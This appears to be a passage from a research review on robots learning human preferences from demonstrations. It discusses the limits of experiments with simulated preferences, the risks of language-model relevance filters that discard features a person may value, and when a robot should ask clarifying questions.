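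The experiments provide little evidence about how often people misstate what they value. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues generated all their preferences and reasons by computer, and they acknowledge that reasons from real people may be unreliable or expensive to collect. Researchers told participants what to value or which feature to teach in Masked IRL's real-robot test, Merker and colleagues' study, and Bobu and colleagues' online study. This let them score the results, but participants didn't have to work out their own preferences.

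Using a language model to judge relevance saves people's time, but its judgement may not suit the person the robot is working for. Merker and colleagues' filter keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly cause a clearly undesirable outcome, and it rejects doubtful cases. If someone had an unusual reason to keep the mug away from the fork, the filter would remove that feature before the robot could ask about it. Ignoring a valued feature does more harm than keeping an unvalued one, so the robot should ask about doubtful cases. Masked IRL has less of this problem when the person gives a clear instruction, but when the instruction is vague, it also relies on the language model's guess.

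A robot could limit the number of questions by asking only where the demonstrations are ambiguous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result on free directions means that a designer who knows the environment can find these ambiguities before recording any demonstrations. The delivery example has one, between the goal and the tile, and one question resolves it. But the robot would not ask about the habitual courier, whose trips determine both weights. To catch the mistake in that case, it would also have to ask about features whose weights the demonstrations appear to determine.
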